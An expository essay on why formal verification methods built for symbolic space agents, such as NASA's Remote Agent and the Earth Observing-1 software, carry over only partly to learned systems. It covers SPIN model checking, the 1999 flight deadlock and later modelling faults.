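# Why verification methods for symbolic autonomous agents did not carry over to learned systems

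## Symbolic agents, learned systems and what it means to verify them

Formal verification uses mathematics, usually carried out mostly by computer, to show that a system meets its written requirements. Between about 1990 and 2010, engineers in space and robotics learned to apply it to autonomous agents, which are programs that choose their own actions in pursuit of a goal. Those agents were mostly symbolic, meaning that they reasoned over rules, goals and models written by people. The agents that get the most attention today are learned systems, whose behaviour comes mainly from numerical weights set by training, and the older methods have only partly carried over to them.

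### The Remote Agent

NASA's Remote Agent was a program that ran the spacecraft Deep Space 1 for parts of one week in May 1999. Earlier spacecraft mostly followed long lists of timed commands, which people on the ground wrote and checked. *The New Millennium Remote Agent* (Muscettola, Nayak and colleagues, 1998) puts the ground crew of the Cassini mission to Saturn at 100 to 300 people. The Remote Agent's operators did not know the exact conditions on board, so they instead gave it goals for a given period and left the details to the software (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*). The flight experiment had only two standing goals: spend an hour a day working out the spacecraft's orbit, and run the ion engine for at most twelve hours (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000, *Remote Agent Experiment*).

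The planner turns goals into a schedule using a written model of the spacecraft. The orbit goal does not mention a camera, but in the model an orbit calculation needs pictures of certain asteroids, so the planner queries the navigation software for suitable asteroids and schedules a picture of each. In the rule Muscettola and colleagues print for this step, the camera must be healthy, in its ready mode, and idle just before and just after the picture. The spacecraft must hold one fixed orientation throughout, and 140 units of power come off the available budget. If the spacecraft is pointing elsewhere, the planner adds a turn, which has conditions of its own. The planner builds the plan by finding something unsupported in it, adding whatever would support it, and checking that the times and quantities still fit. If they do not, it undoes its latest choice. On Deep Space 1's 20 MHz processor,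 each plan took 50 to 90 minutes.

The finished plan is still coarse. One entry may just be "take navigation images", with a range of permitted start times. The executive, which carries out the plan, breaks that entry into commands to turn on the camera and then take a series of snapshots, and it checks that the camera stays on the whole time.

Livingstone, the diagnosis system, receives a copy of every command. When the executive powers up the camera, Livingstone's model predicts that the sensors will show the switch in the "on" position and a current flowing. If the readings disagree, Livingstone searches for the most likely failure that would explain them. The switch may be stuck, or a sensor may be faulty, since the model covers sensor failures too. Livingstone then uses the same model to find the easiest way to get the camera working again, such as repeating the command or resetting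 a device, and passes the first step to the executive. If the repair works, the plan continues, because the planner leaves some slack for such repairs. If every remedy fails, the executive drops the rest of the plan and puts the spacecraft in standby mode, and the planner makes a new plan that doesn't use the camera.

The planner and Livingstone each pair a general reasoning engine with a model specific to the mission, and the executive works in much the same way. The engines could move to another spacecraft unchanged. The models hold statements such as "do not take images while thrusting", separate from the code that acts on them. Bernard and colleagues argue that engineers can read and check flight rules more easily in this form than in conventional flight software. Muscettola and colleagues chose to have the agent reason out its responses, rather than have engineers work them all out beforehand,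 because a long mission offers too many combinations of failures to list. As a result, nobody would see the agent's command sequences before it produced them.

### Learned systems

A neural network contains no statements of that kind. Its first layer takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, multiplies them by weights, adds up the products and passes each sum through a simple function. The next layer does the same to the results with its own weights. The last layer's numbers are the output, such as the position of an asteroid in the image or an angle for a steering wheel. Training starts with more or less arbitrary weights and uses many examples to adjust them towards values that give smaller errors. Engineers choose the examples, the layout of the network and the measure of error, but not the weights, of which there may be billions.

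Researchers in the Remote Agent's time knew about learned control. Pecheur's *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA*, written soon after the flight, mentions neural networks as an alternative to models designed by people. Pecheur describes the learning as happening mostly before the system enters service, though some may continue afterwards.

A language model is a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to continue text. It becomes an agent when engineers add a harness, which is ordinary software that gives it tools, memory and permissions. Given the asteroid goal, the model would produce text, some of it in a format that the harness recognises as a request to use a tool, such as one that looks up the navigation data, turns the spacecraft or switches on the camera. The harness runs the tool and adds the result to the text, and the model continues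 from there. The model may well write out a plan first, but that plan is also text, and it need not be based on a written rule like the one for the Remote Agent's camera.

### Verification, validation and the trouble with testing

NASA's systems engineering handbook describes verification as showing that "the product was done right" and validation as showing that "the right product was done". Verification means collecting evidence that the product meets every "shall" in its specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. Validation means testing the product in its intended setting to find out whether it serves the people who wanted it.

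A product can pass verification and still fail validation if its specification calls for the wrong behavior, and the Remote Agent came close to doing so. Its six-day flight scenario had the planner switch the camera off after each use. In March 1999, two months before the flight, the Deep Space 1 project decided against this because of worries about thermal effects. A proof that the planner always switched the camera off would have been correct, but it would have verified behavior the project did not want.

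Researchers use "verification" and "validation" in different ways. Pecheur counts any mechanised check as verification and keeps "validation" for human review, while the Remote Agent team called its whole flight a validation, meaning a demonstration that new technology works. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) uses "verification" for methods that give high confidence, though not necessarily certainty, that a system will satisfy formal constraints.

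Engineers ordinarily verify flight software by running it through scenarios with prepared inputs and expected outputs. Pecheur gives several reasons why this suits an autonomous agent badly. A conventional spacecraft receives its operators' commands through an open channel, where a tester can plug in, whereas an autonomous agent generates its commands on board. The agent must also have a response to every combination of events that human controllers would otherwise have handled. And its parts run concurrently, so the same inputs can lead to different behaviour depending on which part runs first, and a scenario that passes once may fail when repeated unchanged. The deadlock that stopped the Remote Agent in flight in 1999, when two parts of the program each waited for the other, was a fault of this sort.

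The Remote Agent team also had very little time on the testbeds most like the real spacecraft, because these ran no faster than real time and other teams needed them. The team managed ten tests in four weeks on one of them. It ran hundreds of tests on cheap simulators but only two on the testbed closest to the flight hardware.

In a late round of tests, the engineers wanted to know whether the planner could produce a new plan at any moment of the two-day scenario when a failure might require one. There were 172,800 possible moments, one for each second. The engineers identified by hand 25 points in the scenario where the shape of the plan would change, and ran 88 tests around them. The tests revealed two new bugs and showed that the planner would fail at about 0.5% of start times. This approach depended on people who knew the model well enough to guess where the planner was likely to fail.

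Bernard and colleagues argue that the Remote Agent's behaviour does not differ in kind from that of conventional fault protection, which also acts without orders from the ground, and that testing can establish confidence in both. Yet their report, written after the flight, recommends formal methods for the reasoning engines, and that recommendation has held up better than their confidence in testing. Twenty years after the flight, Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, still judged testing and simulation insufficient on their own for autonomous robots.

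### A camera and two tasks

Havelund, Lowry and colleagues mention a conflict in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* that makes a good toy example. One task turns the camera on and then takes a picture. Another turns the camera off, say, to save power. Nothing fixes when the second task acts relative to the first.

A state is a full description of the situation at one instant. Here a state consists of three facts: whether the camera is on, how far the picture task has got (not started, ready to shoot, finished), and whether the power-saving task has acted. That allows 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 combinations, of which 8 can arise if the camera is off at the start. The possible states and the steps between them make up the state space.

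A sensible specification would be that whenever the picture task is ready to shoot, the camera is on. Temporal logic is a notation for statements about order in time. It writes □ for "always" and ◇ for "eventually", so the requirement becomes:

□(ready → on)

The toy system violates the specification when the picture task turns the camera on, the power-saving task turns it off, and the picture task is then ready to take a picture while the camera is off. Such a sequence of steps is called a counterexample. The steps can occur in three orders, and only this one causes the fault, so a tester might run the program many times and never see it.

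The Remote Agent used a lock table to handle such conflicts. Before a task could bring about a property such as "camera on", it had to lock that property, which kept other tasks from bringing about the opposite. Havelund and colleagues required every task to release all its locks before it ended. They also required that if a locked property broke, for example because the camera lost power, every task that relied on it would eventually be informed. In outline, they wrote this as □(broken → ◇informed). A single state cannot violate an "eventually" requirement, because the event might still happen later. A counterexample has to be a run that continues forever, or stops for good, without the event.

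A system with twelve states is easy to check by hand, but real systems are much larger. Livingstone's model of Deep Space 1 included twelve power switches, each with seven possible modes (on, off, stuck on and so forth). Those switches alone allow 7¹² combinations, or nearly 14 billion.

### What any verification needs

*Trustworthy AI* (2020) sets out the standard verification problem as showing that a system M, in an environment E, satisfies a property P, written E, M ⊨ P. M may be a short program or a self-driving car that uses a neural network to interpret camera images. Whatever M is, and whatever tool does the checking, verification requires a model of E, a model of M and a formal specification of P. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) lists all three among the main challenges for systems that use machine learning.

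One is a description of the system that a person or a program can analyse. For the toy camera this was the list of states and steps. It can also be the program's own code, or an abstraction, which is a simplified version that keeps what matters for the property in question. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that build such a description while they learn, so people would not have to write it by hand. The description has to support conclusions about runs that nobody has tried, which a log of a thousand successful runs does not. It also has to cover the system's surroundings. According to *Using SPIN*, the manual of a tool that searches state spaces automatically, a formal model must include things that a program usually leaves out, such as worst-case assumptions about the environment.

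Verification also needs a specification whose terms refer to something observable. "The camera is on" meets this requirement because it means that a switch is in a certain position and a current is present. On Deep Space 1, small programs called monitors translated raw readings into such terms, for example turning 0.3 amps into "current is non-zero". Before anyone can verify that "the picture is scientifically useful", somebody has to decide which measurements would settle it.

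Finally, engineers need some reason to think that the description matches reality. Pecheur says that every verification result depends on this assumption, and gives the example of a property that holds in a model with four components but fails with five. The assumption is fairly safe for ordinary software, because engineers can judge a program against a fixed, known model of the machine it runs on. But *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* points out that a robot acts in surroundings its designers only partly know.

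Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, raised the same worry about nuclear warning systems. In 1960 an American early-warning radar picked up the rising moon, and the system reported a missile attack. A proof that the system was correct would not have prevented this if the people who wrote the specification had also forgotten the moon. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, draws a milder conclusion that seems right, which is that testing is still necessary after a proof because all models simplify.

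The Remote Agent team had a smaller version of this problem. They tested the planner on the assumption that the spacecraft could complete any turn within 20 minutes, but some real turns took over an hour. On the first day of the flight, the onboard planner found a correct plan but backtracked far more than an identical copy had on the ground the day before, under what everyone believed were the same conditions. The engineers later traced the difference to a file of asteroid targets that differed between the spacecraft and the testbed.

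## How model checking found errors in the Remote Agent's executive

In April and May 1997, two years before the flight, a new verification group at NASA's Ames Research Center tried a model checker on part of the Remote Agent's executive. A model checker is a program that automatically searches a system's possible states for behaviour that violates a specification. The group had a couple of months and wanted to find errors rather than prove the executive correct, so it ruled out theorem provers, which need an expert to guide each proof. Havelund and Visser recall in *Program Model Checking as a New Trend* that the group chose SPIN, a free tool from Bell Labs. SPIN's modelling language resembles a programming language and allows new processes to start during a run, as they did in the executive.

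### How SPIN searches a state space

SPIN's users describe a system in the language PROMELA as a set of processes that run concurrently and communicate through messages or shared variables. SPIN turns each process into a finite automaton, a fixed set of states with steps between them. In the toy camera system, the picture task has three states joined by two steps, and the power-saving task has two states joined by one. Every variable must also have a finite range, so a search with enough memory will eventually end.

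SPIN then interleaves the automata, trying every order in which the processes could take their steps. The order matters when processes share data. Pecheur's *Model Checking for Autonomy Software* gives the example of two processes that each read a shared number, add one and write the result back. If the number starts at 0 and one process finishes before the other begins, it ends at 2. If both read it before either writes, both write 1, so it ends at 1.

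SPIN negates the requirement to get a formula describing the runs that would violate it. For the toy camera, □(ready → on) becomes ◇(ready ∧ ¬on), or "at some point the picture task is ready and the camera is off". SPIN converts this formula into another automaton, here with two states. It stays in the first until the picture task is ready with the camera off, then moves to the second, the accepting state. SPIN steps this automaton together with the system, so each combined state records both the system's state and how far a violation has progressed. If the automaton accepts no run of the system, the model meets the requirement. *The Model Checker SPIN* (Holzmann, 1997) explains that looking for bad runs can require far fewer states than confirming that every run is good.

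SPIN searches depth first, following one run as far as it leads and storing each state it reaches, then backing up to the most recent state that still has an untried step. In the camera system, SPIN might first have the picture task turn the camera on and take the picture, after which the power-saving task turns the camera off. This run contains no violation. SPIN then backs up to the state where the camera is on but the picture has not been taken, has the power-saving task act next, and reaches the violation. The steps leading to it form the error trace, which the user can replay in a simulator.

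Requirements that contain "eventually" take more work to check because their counterexamples are infinite runs. A system with finitely many states can run forever only by going round a loop, and a run that stops for good counts as a loop on its last state. SPIN therefore first looks for accepting states reachable from the start, then searches from each one for a path back to it. The counterexample is the path to the loop plus the loop. This method may visit a state twice but stores it only once, and it adds two bits per state, compared with 64 for the classical algorithm.

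Many interleavings differ in ways that cannot affect the result. If one task logs a temperature while another turns on a camera, and the requirement doesn't depend on the order, SPIN can explore one order and skip the other. This technique, called partial-order reduction, turned exponential growth in the number of states into linear growth in the best case Holzmann reports, an algorithm for electing a leader among computers in a ring. More typical savings in memory and time ranged from 10 to 90 percent. Other researchers used a theorem prover to confirm that the reduction doesn't hide violations.

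Even so, the number of states can grow too large to search, a problem called state explosion. K processes with N states each have up to Nᴷ combined states, as with Livingstone's twelve power switches. Real systems stay well below this limit, but they can still exhaust a computer's memory. In Holzmann's example, each state takes 1,000 bytes and the machine has 100 megabytes, so the memory fills after 100,000 states, which is a tenth of a system with a million states. SPIN can instead mark each state with two bits, which often brings the coverage close to 100 percent. But the search may then miss some states, so finding no error no longer proves that there are none.

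### From Lisp to a model

*Verification and validation of AI systems that control deep-space spacecraft* (Lowry, Havelund and Penix, 1997) describes the executive as including an "intelligent" operating system. The executive had three layers. The lowest provided core services for running many tasks at once, the middle included the program that stepped through plans, and the top held programs for the mission's particular tasks. The study dealt with part of the core services, about 3,000 lines of Lisp.

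The researchers reduced these to 500 lines of PROMELA. They kept the operations on the lock table, left out most of the rest, and limited the model to a few tasks and properties. Pecheur mentions that the first versions were still too large for SPIN.

Building the model took two people six weeks, while the checking took about one week. Havelund and Visser found understanding the Lisp code and translating it into PROMELA harder than deciding what to leave out. The code had no documentation and used many layers of macros, which are abbreviations that expand into further code, and PROMELA was much less expressive than Lisp. They thought that with automatic translation, some help with the simplification and the programmer doing the checking, the whole job might have taken a day. Pecheur was less sure about the programmer's part, expecting that the executive's designers would have had much less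 trouble understanding the code but would have struggled to learn SPIN and to reduce the model to a manageable size.

This was a lot of work for a small piece of software. Lowry puts the Mars Pathfinder flight software at 160,000 lines in *Software Construction and Analysis Tools for Future Space Missions*. At the 1997 rate, modelling all of it would have taken around 12 person-years, and the model would almost certainly have been too large to search. The method was practical only if someone could pick out a small part worth checking.

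Simplifying a program to model it can add or remove errors. Every error that SPIN found in the model was also in the Lisp code, but the model may have left out other errors in the code, as Havelund and colleagues acknowledge. They simplified the code informally, before anyone had stated the properties to check, and did not try to prove that the model preserved the program's errors. SPIN searched the model exhaustively, but an exhaustive search of a model with a few tasks is weak evidence about a spacecraft running many more. For this reason, as Pecheur notes, some people call model checking a falsification method, meaning a way to prove systems wrong rather than right.

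### Two properties and five errors

With the engineers' help, the researchers settled on the two properties of the lock table: tasks release their locks, and they are eventually informed if a property they rely on breaks. The first didn't need temporal logic, so the researchers put an assertion at the end of each task in the model, and SPIN checked it whenever a run reached that point. For the second, they counted a task as informed once it had ended, either by itself or because the executive had aborted it.

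The model violated both properties. Each search covered between 3,000 and 200,000 states, took between half a second and 20 seconds, and used at most 7 megabytes of memory, so the researchers could search exhaustively.

The error traces revealed five errors in the code. One broke the rule about releasing locks, three broke the rule about informing tasks, and the fifth made some code run twice. Havelund and colleagues call all five concurrency errors in their abstract, but in the body of the paper they apply that label only to the first four and describe the fifth as a non-serious efficiency problem. Four seems the fairer count, because the executive's developers considered four of the errors important, according to Pecheur, and Havelund and Visser later mention only four.

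The lock error could occur as a task was finishing. For example, the camera might lose power when a task has begun to release its lock on "camera on" but has not yet removed the lock from the table. The executive interrupts the task because of the power loss, and the task ends without removing the lock. The property is then still reserved when a later task needs the camera off. The programmer had made sure that an interrupted task would release its locks, but that protection covered all of the task's code except the release itself.

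The developers said that testing would probably have missed these errors, and that one of them exposed a major design flaw. Their opinion carries some weight because they knew the code and had little reason to flatter the verification group, but nobody checked it by having testers look for the same errors.

### The missed event

One of the three violations of the second property involved a daemon, a process that runs in the background. The daemon compared the lock table with the executive's database of everything currently true on board. If a task had locked "camera on" and the camera had come on, but the database now listed it as off, the daemon had to interrupt the tasks that relied on the camera being on.

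The daemon was normally asleep, and any change to the lock table or the database woke it. Each change also increased a counter, so that the daemon could tell whether anything had happened while it was busy. In outline, it ran this loop:

```
repeat forever:
    compare the lock table with the database and repair any mismatch
    if the counters have not changed since the last round:
        sleep until the next event
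```

This looks safe. If an event occurs while the daemon is comparing the tables, the counters will have changed and the daemon will go round again. If an event occurs while the daemon is asleep, it will wake up. SPIN found a run in which the event falls between the two. With the camera as the example, and a counter total of 7 for illustration, it goes like this:

1. The daemon compares the lock table with the database and finds no mismatch.
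2. It adds up the counters and gets 7, the same as before. It therefore takes the branch that leads to sleep.
3. Before the daemon has gone to sleep, the scheduler switches to another process. The camera loses power, the database records this, and the total rises to 8. The event sends out a wake-up signal, but the daemon is not yet asleep, so the signal has no effect.
4. The scheduler switches back to the daemon, which continues from where it was and goes to sleep. It does not look at the counters again.
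5. The task that needs the camera carries on, and nobody tells it that the camera is off.

A later event might still wake the daemon and correct the problem, but the requirement fails in a run where no such event occurs. Each line of the loop does what the programmer intended, and the error appears only if another process acts between the test and the sleep.

The researchers suggested putting the test and the sleep inside a critical section, a stretch of code during which the scheduler may not switch to another process:

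```
repeat forever:
    compare the lock table with the database and repair any mismatch
    critical section:
        if the counters have not changed since the last round:
            sleep until the next event
```

Now the event in step 3 can occur only before the test or after the daemon has fallen asleep. If it occurs before the test, the total is 8 and the daemon repeats its loop; if it occurs after the daemon has fallen asleep, the signal wakes the daemon.

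Programmers had made this kind of mistake before. Holzmann describes a distributed operating system in which a process could go to sleep and never wake up. The designer, who had found the fault by experiment and proposed a repair, wanted to know whether a model checker would have found the fault and whether the repair was sound. SPIN found the original fault in a few seconds and, in a few more, showed that the repaired version could also fail. A process that had just woken up checked again whether its resource was available without first reclaiming the lock that protected the check. The model had at most 300 reachable states, yet Holzmann thinks an error like this could stump the most experienced designers for weeks.

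The daemon's counters also show how a program can be simplified safely. In the Lisp program the counters can grow without limit, and every new value creates a new state, but the daemon only needs to know whether the values have changed. The researchers had no tool for this kind of simplification in 1997, but Havelund and colleagues later described one for Java programs. The user removes the counters and names a condition to keep, such as "these two counters are equal", which the tool tracks as a true-or-false variable. If the counters are equal and one of them goes up, the variable becomes false. If they already differ, the increase may or may not make them equal, and when the tool cannot determine which, the model checker tries both. The simplified program can therefore do everything the original can, and possibly more, so a reported error may be a false alarm, but the simplification does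 not hide real errors.

The Ames researchers presented their study at the International SPIN Workshop in Paris in November 1998 (*SPIN98 Workshop*, 1998). Six months later, the same kind of error stopped the Remote Agent in flight, this time in a part of the executive that they had not checked.

### Ordinary code in an unusual program

None of the five errors was in the agent's reasoning. The model that SPIN searched dealt with tasks, locks and a daemon, much as a model of an operating system might, and contained no mission goals or rules about the spacecraft. Pecheur concludes that autonomy software built with conventional programming techniques raises much the same verification problems as communication protocols or other safety-critical controllers.

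Mars Pathfinder, which had no such agent, suffered from a concurrency error in July 1997, weeks after the study. According to Lowry, an important process that managed the spacecraft's data bus sometimes had to wait for a minor one that handled weather data. If a third process, for communications, became active during the wait, it could delay the important process for so long that a watchdog timer reset the system. The mission lost some science data because of the resets. Engineers later judged that tests of only the software's inputs and outputs could not have detected the fault.

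The 1997 study is therefore good evidence that model checking could find errors in the program that ran the agent's plans, but not evidence about whether the plans were good. Researchers studied that question separately by checking the models that planners use. Pecheur believed that model checking could not verify a complete agent, which combines a reasoning engine with a model.

The executive suited SPIN for reasons that had little to do with its being part of an agent. The behavior being checked was discrete, since a task either holds a lock or does not, and the daemon is either asleep or awake. People could read the source code, though with difficulty, and work out which operations affected the locks, so they could discard most of the program and still have a model that matched the original in the behavior being checked. The errors were also in particular lines. Once the researchers had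 the trace of the missed event, they could point to the test and the sleep and suggest a repair that left the rest of the executive unchanged.

A neural network that locates asteroids in images also has readable source code, but all of that code can be correct while the network gives the wrong position, because the error comes from the weights. Engineers usually cannot isolate the few thousand weights that matter for one requirement, the way the Ames group isolated the lock table, and they cannot fix the error by putting two lines of code inside a critical section. However, if the harness around a language model runs several agents at once, it may well have locks and processes that sleep until an event occurs, and a model checker can look for missed events there without analyzing the weights.

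## The deadlock in flight in 1999 and the later faults on Earth Observing-1

The Remote Agent team expected to have three weeks on Deep Space 1, starting on 10 May 1999. On 6 May, a fault sent the spacecraft into safe mode, and recovery took about a week. The project then took back the third week to prepare for an asteroid encounter in July. With one week left, the team skipped a 12-hour run meant to build confidence, in which the agent would have carried out a plan made on the ground. The team went straight to the two-day run, in which the agent would plan on board.

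### Five days in May

At 11:04 a.m. Pacific time on Monday 17 May, a telemetry packet confirmed that the run had started. The engineers soon became worried because the line on their graph of the planner's search strayed from the straight diagonal that would have meant no backtracking. The mismatched file of asteroid targets had caused the planner to backtrack, but it still found a correct plan. Nayak and colleagues count this as a demonstration that the planner could cope with last-minute changes to its goals. That is fair, but the mismatch also means that the copy of the planner on the ground, which the team used to predict the one in space, had been solving a different problem.

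The team had arranged for the camera's switch to appear stuck in the "on" position. The agent could not turn the camera off as planned, so it made a new plan that left the camera on. It then turned the spacecraft towards its target asteroids, took pictures and started the ion engine. At around 7:00 on Tuesday morning, the engineers saw that the agent had not shut the engine down when it should have. The executive had stopped working through the plan, although the spacecraft and the rest of the agent were healthy. The executive still accepted single commands from the ground, so the engineers used these to gather information and then ended the run. They estimated that the run had met 70% of the experiment's objectives.

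By late afternoon the team had found the cause, a missing critical section in the code that carried out plans. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission, gave the agent much of the credit in its press release *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999), which said the agent had provided a list of possible reasons for the bug. Nayak and colleagues describe people making the diagnosis from data they had extracted through the executive. Their account is easier to believe, because Livingstone's model described the spacecraft's hardware and not the agent's own code.

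The team quickly wrote a patch. Overnight, in about ten hours, it also designed and tested a six-hour run to cover the remaining 30% of the objectives. On Wednesday the project approved the new run but refused to send the patch, which had not been tested enough. The Remote Agent's engineers had been making similar decisions for months. From January 1999 a board of senior team members voted on every proposed change to the code and rejected 18 of 66, including 6 of the last 10. Any fix altered a program that had already been through several rounds of tests, and there was less and less time to repeat them. The board often preferred to fly with a known bug and choose a scenario that avoided it.

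JPL's *Autonomous Remote Agent*, a short summary of the experiment, mentions an analysis showing that it was safe to continue without the fix. Nayak and colleagues explain that experience on the ground testbeds made a second deadlock within six hours seem very unlikely. This argument was weak because the same experience had not led the team to expect the first one. A contingency procedure was a better safeguard, because it would have let the team meet most of the objectives even if the deadlock had recurred.

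The second run, on Friday 21 May, went well until it was time to start the engine. The agent stopped partway through the startup sequence because it had received no confirmation that the engine had changed state. A reading had disappeared somewhere between the flight software and the program that passed messages to the agent, so the agent's estimate of the engine's state was wrong for a time. In a report dated nine months later, Bernard and colleagues write that nobody had determined why the reading was lost. The team knew that the agent was vulnerable to lost messages. Resending the readings at regular intervals would have solved the problem, but the team had considered this beyond the scope of an experiment. The wrong estimate did no harm, and the agent went on to handle three more simulated faults: an electronics unit that needed reactivating, a broken sensor and a thruster that would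 not fire.

NASA could therefore announce that the experiment had met 100% of its objectives. The objectives were abilities to demonstrate, such as making a plan on board or replanning after a failure. They did not include running without software faults, and two occurred in 35 hours of operation.

### Two tasks, each waiting for the other

Havelund and colleagues published the faulty code with the names changed. In outline, one of the two tasks involved ran this loop:

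```
repeat forever:
    if the counter for event 1 has not changed since the last round:
        sleep until event 1
    note the new value of the counter
    signal event 2
```

The other task waited for event 2 and signalled event 1, so the two normally took turns. The deadlock arises like this:

1. The first task checks the counter for event 1, finds it unchanged and takes the branch that leads to sleep.
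2. Before it falls asleep, the scheduler switches to the second task, which signals event 1. The counter goes up, but the signal has no effect because the first task is still awake.
3. The second task goes to sleep until event 2.
4. The scheduler switches back to the first task, which goes to sleep until event 1.

Only the first task can signal event 2, and only the second can signal event 1, so both sleep forever. In 1997, SPIN had found the same gap between a test and a sleep in the executive's daemon, but in that case a later event might still have woken the daemon.

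The deadlock had not appeared in more than 300 hours of system-level tests on JPL's testbed. Nicola Muscettola, one of the agent's developers, said in the press release that the team had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing it. The fault occurs only if the scheduler switches tasks at one particular point. Testers do not control the timing of the switch, which depends on whatever else the computer is doing. Even 3,000 clean runs do not rule out a rare deadlock. If each run had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of deadlock, all 3,000 would still pass about one time in twenty. The chance may also have been higher in space, where the timing was different.

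The 1997 study could not have found this deadlock, because programmers wrote the code after the study ended. Havelund and colleagues add that the study was a trial of the technique, and that their group had neither the mandate nor the resources to verify the whole executive. A verification result applies only to the version checked, and at the 1997 pace, checking the new code might have taken more weeks of translation by hand. Adding a critical section to the daemon also did not stop programmers from making the same mistake elsewhere.

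### A weekend with Java PathFinder

The Ames verification group heard about the failure soon after it happened and offered to help. On Friday 21 May the Remote Agent team gave the group the executive's source code, without saying where the fault was, and challenged the group to see how long formal methods would take to find the fault. The group set a deadline of Monday, when the Remote Agent team would be back from mission control. It called this a "clean room" experiment because its members would have no contact with anyone who knew the answer.

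The group split in two. One half read the code and picked out about 700 lines that looked questionable, although it wasn't sure they contained the fault. On Saturday afternoon it gave these lines to the other half and explained how the code worked, but not where it suspected an error. The second half spent most of its time understanding the code. It needed only about two hours to reduce the suspicious part to a form that a model checker could search, and by Sunday morning it had a small Java model.

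The group used Java because it had spent eight months building Java PathFinder, which translates Java programs into PROMELA for SPIN to search. The tool was meant to avoid the hand translation that had taken up so much of the 1997 study. Somebody still had to rewrite the relevant part of the executive from Lisp into Java, but Java has built-in commands for tasks that wait for and signal each other, so the model could stay close to the original. To limit the number of states, the group had the event counters cycle through 0, 1 and 2. Three new events therefore look the same as none, which could in principle distort the result, and the group had not proved that it didn't. SPIN reported a deadlock, which turned out to be the one that had stopped the Remote Agent.

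The group wanted to know whether its tools could have found the bug before the flight, and the experiment is weak evidence that they could. The group already knew that the executive contained a serious fault, and had heard that it involved a "handshake" between a planner process and an executive process. Members of both halves of the group also recognised the pattern from 1997, which greatly narrowed the search. In effect, people found the fault by reading the code, and SPIN confirmed it. Before the flight, nobody would have known which 700 lines to pick, and checking other suspicious passages might have taken the whole weekend.

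The confirmation was still useful. Reading the code had raised only a suspicion, as Havelund and colleagues point out, whereas SPIN produced a run in which the fault occurs. But people who had not written the code recognised the pattern within a weekend, so the developers could probably have used the 1997 result to find it before the flight, with little effort, by searching the executive for every test followed by a sleep.

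### Wrong models on Earth Observing-1

The Remote Agent ran too briefly to reveal what usually goes wrong with such an agent. The Autonomous Sciencecraft software on Earth Observing-1, a NASA satellite, left a longer record. It analysed pictures on board for signs of eruptions, floods or changes in ice, and its planner could then schedule more pictures of the same place. An executive turned the plan into commands, and both it and the planner relied on written models of the spacecraft. The first tests were in 2003, and by January 2005 the software was running the satellite's routine operations around the clock.

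JPL's *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report* counts about 25 anomalies in the 22 months to July 2005. Many were minor, but four led to the loss of planned images. JPL says the most common cause was an incorrect model of the spacecraft. That ranking is uncertain, because JPL classes six of the fourteen anomalies it describes individually as software errors, five as modelling errors and three as operator errors. The classes also overlap. In September 2003 one of the satellite's instruments rejected a command with some incorrect fields. JPL calls this a software error, but ground tests missed it because the simulated instrument did not check a field that the real one required. The classification may therefore understate how often the team was wrong about the spacecraft.

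The team had been careful. *Safe Agents in Space* (Tran, Chien and colleagues, 2005) explains that the engineers built the models from operations documents, then had the planner generate commands for observations the satellite had already made. They compared these with the commands the ground staff had actually sent, replayed recorded telemetry through the software, and had specialists review the models. But they had no testbed with the real instruments, and the simulators they wrote instead contained mistaken assumptions of their own.

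The simulators for Earth Observing-1 got the timing of the instruments wrong. In flight, the instruments received the command to start collecting data several seconds after the agent had issued it. A scene usually lasts eight seconds, so the delay was a significant part of that time. The delay was the same in later flights, and the engineers changed the model so that the agent would send the command several seconds earlier. Model checking could not have supplied the length of the delay. If the model had the instruments responding at once, a model checker would have correctly confirmed that every picture starts on time in that model.

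A fault in July 2004 was more like a logical error. One rule in the executive's model required the transceiver's voltage and current to be at the right level before the agent could switch it on, but those readings mean nothing until the transceiver is on. The agent therefore did not start a scheduled downlink, and the operators had to start it by hand. The testbed had no transceiver, and its simulator always showed the values for "on", so the rule had passed every test. A model checker would easily have found the circular condition if its input had included how the readings behave, but engineers who knew to include that would probably not have written the rule.

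Another rule in the planner's model failed in January 2005, when operators switched the transceiver on by hand for an unscheduled contact. The rule allowed the transceiver only to go from off to on or from on to off. The next scheduled contact would have switched it on when it was already on, so the planner detected a conflict and deleted that contact. Model checking could have found this fault before the flight if the model had included operators who might use the switch at any moment. SPIN's manual recommends this kind of worst-case assumption about a system's surroundings.

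Some of the other anomalies resembled the deadlock of 1999. One of the satellite's computers reset itself if a routine that checked its memory went more than eight seconds without running. In November 2003, a higher-priority task belonging to the agent kept the routine waiting while the satellite was taking a picture, and the computer reset. The engineers could not reproduce the fault on the testbed and found the likely cause by reading the code. In May 2005, a new ground procedure deleted a file while the planner was reading it, and the planner stopped running. Model checking is well suited to faults like these, because each process did what its programmers intended and the faults arose only from the timing.

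The planner's reasoning caused the worst single loss. In February 2005, while trying to separate two overlapping scenes, it put the spacecraft into an abnormal state that it could not correct. Every later scene conflicted with that state, so the planner kept deleting scenes, and the mission lost 11. JPL classes this as a modelling error, although the engineers fixed it by patching the scheduling algorithm. In June the planner again had trouble with two overlapping scenes and left the instruments' covers open without a command to close them.

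Model checking is good at finding faults that follow from what people have written down, even faults that depend on a very unlikely order of events, but it cannot detect when what they wrote is false. Mismatches between the model and the world were therefore a problem well before neural networks controlled spacecraft. They caused trouble on Earth Observing-1 even though engineers had written and reviewed every rule.

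Once a fault had appeared, the engineers could at least correct the false statement, as with the errors SPIN found in 1997. They moved the instrument command forward by a few seconds and deleted both transceiver rules. If a network had learned the wrong delay, they would have had to retrain it or correct its output with ordinary code, and then check whether anything else had changed.

### Perseverance

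The Mars rover Perseverance has used an onboard planner for its daily work since 5 October 2023. According to *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024), the planner addresses a problem that every earlier Mars rover also had: people on Earth cannot predict well what resources an activity will use on Mars. The planner moves activities when earlier ones finish early or late, or when the battery and the temperature differ from the forecast.

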